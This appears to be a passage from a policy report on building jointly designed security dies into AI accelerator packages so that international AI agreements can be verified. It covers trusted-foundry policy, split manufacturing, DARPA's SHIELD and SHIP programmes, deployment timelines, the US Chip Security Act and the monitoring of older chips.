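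*NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports the conclusions of a 27-member expert panel that compared the two approaches. Cost was one reason for the change. The department can't afford its own modern factories, and IBM had paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip business. The new method also lets commercial factories make military chips in large numbers without cleared workers or classified buildings.

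The panel also saw a weakness in relying on clearances, because it is reasonable to assume that cleared workers have not sabotaged a chip but impossible to prove it. The Trusted Foundry programme concentrated on fabrication, but the panel thought masks and wafers were the hardest things for an adversary to alter unnoticed. It rated design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration as the riskiest stages.

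That supports the case for watching a security die's assembly closely. The panel's low rating of fabrication risk is less reassuring for a treaty, because the panel was considering an adversary who would have to get past a commercial foundry's controls. A treaty party might be able to order its own foundry to cheat.

The panel also had doubts about the new method. It called the name misleading because nobody can measure assurance as a number, and it found that the method was still a prototype. The checks also depend on foundries agreeing to share their data. The panel recommended using both approaches for the most sensitive chips, with clearances used mainly to protect secrets and data used mainly to detect alterations.

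Progress was slow. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a January 2021 deadline for new security standards. The National Security Agency (NSA) had declined to help lead the work because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. A congressional committee complained that, before planning the change, the department wanted proof that the new method was at least as good as the old one, although proving any security model is very difficult.

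The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) sets out the current policy of "evidence-based assurance". Officials must weigh a supplier's accreditation alongside test results, security features and other evidence. They should still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can.

Newer guidance covers custom chips in more detail. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two reports from August 2026. One catalogues threats, and the other sets out practices for the lowest of three assurance levels. But Rambus notes that both reports mainly address packages with a single die, not packages with several.

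### Splitting a chip between two plants

Split manufacturing is a way to get a modern chip from a foundry without trusting it completely. The foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant adds the upper layers. The foundry never receives the full design, so it should struggle to work out which transistors to alter. The trusted plant can use older equipment because the upper wires are larger.

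IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its Trusted Integrated Chips programme in 2011 to develop the technique. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported measurements from 130-nanometre test chips that two plants had made this way, splitting the work just above the first layer of wiring. This showed that the manufacturing could work, at least on an old process.

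Whether it hides the design is less certain. Layout software places connected circuits close together to keep wires short, so a foundry can guess the missing wires by joining each loose end to a nearby one that fits. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed in 2013 that this kind of attack could recover 96% of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits. If the guesses were independent, the foundry would have only a 13% chance of guessing all of 50 wires correctly, but a Trojan might need only one or two correct wires.

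The researchers responded by rearranging the connection points so that the nearest match would often be wrong. Another team, Imeson and colleagues, proposed a stronger defence the same year. They moved selected wires to a separate trusted layer until every gate looked the same to the foundry as at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* is 16, a foundry that alters one gate has a 1-in-16 chance of choosing the right one. It could alter all 16, but then inspectors with a microscope would have 16 changes to find. The method is designed for a foundry that already knows what the circuit does, which matters for a security die because its design would be public. It needs extra wiring, and more of it as *k* rises.

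An interposer can serve as the trusted layer. Williams and colleagues explain that a passive interposer hides the connections between chiplets from the foundries that make the chiplets, and that an active one can also hold some of the logic. They describe this approach as highly effective against targeted Trojans but give no results from attacks on interposers. A trusted interposer would add little protection in an accelerator whose interposer and compute dies come from the same company.

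### SHIELD's identity die

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has already tried putting a separate security chip into other companies' packages. DARPA (2014) announced the SHIELD programme to fight counterfeits, after investigators had linked more than a million suspect parts to supply-chain problems in two years. DARPA planned to make a "dielet" 0.1 millimetres square that could fit inside the package of almost any chip. Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) reports contracts of $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for SRI International and $4.1 million for Draper Laboratory.

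SRI built a working dielet and embedded it in the package of a commercial programmable chip. Kane, Braun and colleagues describe how it works in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*. A handheld reader powers the dielet by radio and sends it a challenge. The dielet encrypts its answer with a 256-bit secret key, and a remote server that has the key checks the result. This takes one or two seconds.

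AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, based on an interview with DARPA's Serge Leef, reports that a dielet contains 100,000 transistors and costs less than a cent. Its sensors can detect heat and X-rays, and it is designed to destroy itself or record the tampering if someone removes it. At the time of the interview, the programme was in its final stages and had reached technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. DARPA was looking for organisations to adopt the technology, but it is unclear whether any military system ever used it.

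SHIELD is encouraging evidence that a tiny, cheap die can identify a package, but a security die's task would be much harder. The dielet communicates only by radio, so it can't measure or control the chip beside it. An accelerator's metal lid would probably also block the signal. The server holds a copy of every key, so, as with the shared keys in TRoCS, whoever runs it could imitate any dielet.

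If treaty inspectors X-rayed every finished package, they could set off the X-ray sensors that protect a security die from tampering. The die would need to tolerate a known dose, or the factory could activate the sensors after the inspection.

### Packages with dies from several companies

DARPA's CHIPS programme, which is separate from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, began in 2017. It aimed to let designers build systems from ready-made chiplets instead of designing one large chip. According to Vashistha and colleagues, DARPA wanted to allow different manufacturing processes, functions and materials within a package. Intel, a participant, made its Advanced Interface Bus, a link between chiplets, available royalty-free in 2018.

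The same link appears in the main product of a later programme, State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP). SHIP pays commercial companies to build custom packages for the military on their normal production lines. Intel says SHIP gives the government access to Intel's silicon bridges and stacking technology.

*Intel, Qorvo, and DoD Officially Celebrate Delivery of Microelectronics Advancements* (NSTXL, 2023) reports that BAE Systems, a defence contractor, received the first two prototypes in April 2023. Qorvo supplied a radio module called MCM-1, and Intel supplied MCP-1, which it had finished six quarters early. *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package* (Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, 2023) says that MCP-1 contains an Intel programmable chip, a chiplet for high-speed data links, and another company's chiplet that converts radio signals to digital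 data and back. Silicon bridges connect them.

Lockheed Martin (2024) flew a second Intel package, MCP-2, on a small drone to detect, identify and locate radio emitters at an army test site. The flight was a demonstration, because the company was still looking for opportunities to move the technology into established military programmes.

SHIP is the best precedent for placing a security die beside a compute die. It shows that a major chipmaker will put another company's die into its own package for a government customer. Intel also tested at least 135 MCP-1 packages under heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes, and none failed, which suggests a failure rate below about 2% under those conditions. These tests covered wear but not sabotage, and Poonjolai and colleagues say that work on quantifiable assurance for the packages had only just begun. The US government was also willing to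 rely on Intel, which controlled the main die, the bridges and the assembly.

I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted* reported in 2025 that a DARPA-backed centre in Austin, Texas, was about a year into a 30-month set-up, after which it would build prototypes of stacked packages. A centre like this could be a good place to test a security die without interrupting a commercial production line.

### From one government to two

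Other governments also want chips they can trust. APECS, a European pilot line coordinated by Germany's Fraunhofer society, is developing packages that combine chiplets. China's Information Technology Security Evaluation Center publishes lists of processors that it considers secure and reliable enough for government use. Its first list, in December 2023, contained only Chinese companies' products. Neither a Chinese list like this nor accreditation by the Pentagon does much to reassure the other country's government.

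| Method | Why one government might accept it | Why its rival might not |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | It can investigate and punish its own workers | Those workers might follow its secret orders |
| Production data | The records can expose unusual treatment of a batch | The foundry's government could have them falsified |
| Split manufacturing | Its own plant adds the final wiring | That plant could add harmful connections |
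| Identity dies | It runs the server that holds the keys | It could use the keys to imitate a die |

Production data seems the easiest of these to adapt. A state can't vet its rival's engineers, but both states could receive the same measurements as the machines produce them, and each could install some of its own sensors. This would fit well with joint supervision of a single production line.

Exceptions would be much harder to handle under a treaty. Blessing writes that the Defense Department has often waived its rules on trusted suppliers because of cost or delays. A government can choose to accept that risk in its own equipment, but a treaty waiver for one late shipment of accelerators could give a state a way to cheat, so both states would have to approve it.

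Split manufacturing might be more useful between rivals than it has been within one country. One state could publish a hash of the complete layout, so that it couldn't change the layout later, and keep the upper wiring secret until the other state's plant had made the transistors for all 330 wafers. It would then reveal the wiring, and the other state could check the whole layout against the public source code before the first state's plant added the remaining layers.

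To tamper with the die, the first plant would have to alter transistors without knowing exactly what each one did. The second plant could not add transistors but could connect the existing ones wrongly, so inspectors would still need to check the wiring on samples. The two plants would also need compatible processes and very precise alignment between their layers. Nobody appears to have tried this between rival states, but it would be much easier for a security die than for an accelerator, because the security die could use an old process and a single short production run.

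## How long would it take for security dies to reach most AI chips?

Even if rival states agreed tomorrow to build a security die together, getting it into new accelerators would take years. Accelerators already in data centres would never have one, because their packages are sealed. The time until most AI chips have the die depends on how quickly companies can change their designs and how quickly new chips outnumber old ones.

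### From agreed requirements to first shipments

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding verification hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years from when the manufacturers start work. They call this a rough estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. They also note that, according to some sources, a major architectural change takes about three years from design to rollout.

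The table breaks the work into steps. The durations are guesses, chosen to fit the three-year figure.

| Step | Time | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on requirements and connections | 6–12 months | Building prototypes |
| Design the security die and make samples | 12–18 months | Accelerator redesign |
| Audit the security die | 6–12 months | Auditors can read the code during design, but need samples for microscope work |
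| Redesign the compute die and package | 18–30 months | Design and audit of the security die |
| Test the package's reliability | 6 months | Early tests can use blank dies |

Done one after another, these steps would take 4 to 6.5 years. But the security die could be designed and audited while the accelerator is being redesigned, which would cut the total to 2.5 to 4 years.

The parties would have to agree on the connections first, because the compute die needs a lock and a link for the security die. Designers could finish the security die later. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make an accelerator's compute dies about 16 weeks before it ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If auditors found a flaw in the security die late in the process, designers could replace that die without changing the compute die, as long as the contacts stayed the same. Fixing the same flaw in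 an on-die block would require new masks for the compute die.

### Release cycles and packaging

Nvidia, AMD and Google release new accelerators about once a year, and Huawei has announced similar plans for its Ascend chips. Each one takes more than a year to design, so the companies develop several generations at once. If a security die wasn't ready for one generation, it might be included in the next, a year later. But some releases are updates of an existing design and might have no room for new connections.

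New chip generations can take over quickly once production increases. Epoch AI dates the main increase in Nvidia's Blackwell sales to early and mid-2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell soon largely displaced the previous generation, and that one model, the B300, came to provide most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold. Google can also switch quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the computing power of Google's TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because of a move to more powerful chips.

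However, sales of a new chip can lag its launch. Nvidia launched its Hopper generation in late 2022, but sales didn't take off until 2023. It has recently begun shipping Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

Only a few companies would need to change their designs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025. CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, but supply has remained tight. A 4-square-millimetre security die would take up less than 0.1% of a large interposer, so wafer space would not be a serious limit, but interruptions to production might be. If inspections reduced a packaging factory's output by 5%, its customers would get 5% fewer accelerators.

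Huawei's AI chips would need a separate effort, because US export controls prevent TSMC from making them. The parties would have to adapt the security die to another package and inspect another production chain.

A security die under the memory might take longer to reach most AI chips than one beside the compute die. The move to custom HBM base dies is a good opportunity to add security circuits, but companies are already designing the next base dies. New HBM generations have arrived about every two years, so missing one would cause a longer delay than missing an annual accelerator release.

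### When would new chips outnumber old ones?

Petrie and Aarne add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI development. They base this on earlier Epoch AI data and count from the launch of the new generation. Their total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

More recent data allow a check on the replacement period. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Suppose total capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, every new chip has a security die, and nobody retires old chips. After *t* years,

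older chips' share of capacity = 1 / *g*^*t*

At a growth rate of 2.5 times per year, older chips would make up 40% of capacity after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, total capacity grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's separate estimate for growth in total capacity is close, at 2.6 times in a year.

The table shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions.

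| Assumption | Without a die after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 2.5 times per year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Capacity doubles every year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Capacity grows 1.5 times per year | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5 times, but the die takes a year to reach all new chips | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| 2.5 times, but 10% of new capacity never has the die | 46% | 24% | 16% |

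Slower growth raises these shares because the older chips' share falls only as companies add new ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth may not continue past 2030, when AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. An agreement that limited chip production would also slow the replacement of older chips.

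Retirements would reduce the shares slightly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not model them, because AI chips generally last several years and recent shipments make up most of the total.

If the parties began work in January 2027, the first accelerators with security dies might ship between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. If the die then took a year to reach all new chips, older chips would fall to about 10% of capacity between mid-2032 and the end of 2033. This assumes that capacity keeps growing at its recent pace for seven years, so later dates seem more likely.

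Even a small share of chips without security dies could be dangerous. Epoch AI has estimated that global AI computing capacity passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. One per cent of that is 150,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Petrie and Aarne's estimate also depends on the frontier continuing to advance. If an agreement held training runs at a fixed size, older chips would be powerful enough to be used to break it for as long as they worked.

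### Ways to start earlier

Accelerator companies could prepare for the security die before any agreement exists by leaving an empty site in the package, with power and a management link, and adding an inactive lock to the compute die. Once the parties had an audited security die, they could add it to new packages without waiting for a new compute die design. If the security die was ready in advance, adding it might take less than a year. However, the companies would have to guess which connections a future agreement would need, and accelerators sold with the site empty would stay empty.

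Using a die that is already in the package could be even faster. AMD, for example, could add verification functions to the next version of the MI455X's I/O dies, or perhaps add simple ones to existing chips through firmware. That might be enough for a government that trusts AMD, but a rival government would face the same audit problem as with an on-die block.

Cloud customers could pay for some of the work because they have an obvious interest in confidential computing, which protects their data from the company that runs the data centre. Confidential computing and a security die both need secure identities, attestation and encrypted links. But customers have little reason to pay for operation counts or for a lock that foreign governments control. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra costs would become a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required the hardware.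 For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600, or $1,500 with regulation. A small die could probably fit within that budget, but the cost of audits and tamper protection is less certain.

### The US Chip Security Act

A legal mandate would not depend on customers' willingness to pay. The closest example is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

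In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the bill would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

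The Chip Security Act probably wouldn't lead directly to security dies. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections. It would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible on the day of enactment. A security die that nobody has built would therefore not qualify. The final text may differ.

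Software looks like the easier way to comply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says prototypes of software-based location checks already work on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

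The bill would also leave out most of what a treaty needs. It covers exported chips, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a draft of the bill postponed measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The draft also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Run permissions would therefore need separate legislation.

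A mandate from one government could make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China saw security hardware as an American tracking device, it might be less willing to accept a jointly designed die. The mandate would help a later treaty more if it required companies to reserve space and connections for a die that other governments could help design.

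### Is there a closing window?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments have limited time to act. Today they could reach most new AI chips through a handful of companies, but as other countries build their own chip factories, new hardware rules will need more companies and governments to cooperate. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment, and warns that governments may have about that long to act. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is similar to Petrie and Aarne's upper range, but this is weak confirmation because Aarne worked on both estimates.

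The argument is strongest for rules that the United States and its allies might impose on everyone else. A treaty with China would need China's consent anyway and would cover Chinese factories, though concentration would still make inspection easier.

At the recent growth rate, each year of delay also multiplies the capacity of chips without a security die by about 2.5, regardless of who makes the chips. The percentages in the table would be the same for a programme that started a year later, but inspectors would have to account for about 2.5 times as much older capacity.

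### What would happen to older chips?

The parties to a treaty could not wait for older chips to wear out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could begin immediately if governments allowed access. The parties could also move older chips into fewer, larger data centres, which would be easier to watch.

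Inspectors would have to look beyond the leading AI companies, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. They might also have to monitor data centres with only a few thousand chips, because several could work together on one training run. When owners replaced older accelerators, inspectors would need to confirm that the old ones were destroyed or moved to another monitored site. Otherwise, the upgrades could create a supply of cheap second-hand accelerators without security dies.

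Owners could add external verification devices to some older accelerators. The same report estimates that one FlexHEG design could be ready for such retrofitting in less than two years. These devices would be easier to disconnect than a security die, but they could cover the period before new chips replaced the older ones. Petrie and Aarne add that such devices may be especially important in countries that can't buy the newest Nvidia chips, where older accelerators are likely to stay in use for longer.

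Another option is to limit the connections between older chips. The report's example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens per second, sending the group's text would require only about 4 megabits per second. Training a large model across several groups would require them to exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of 16-bit gradients is 200 gigabytes, which would take 44 hours to send at 10 megabits per second. Owners could compress the gradients or exchange them less often, so the parties would have to review the limit as training methods improved.
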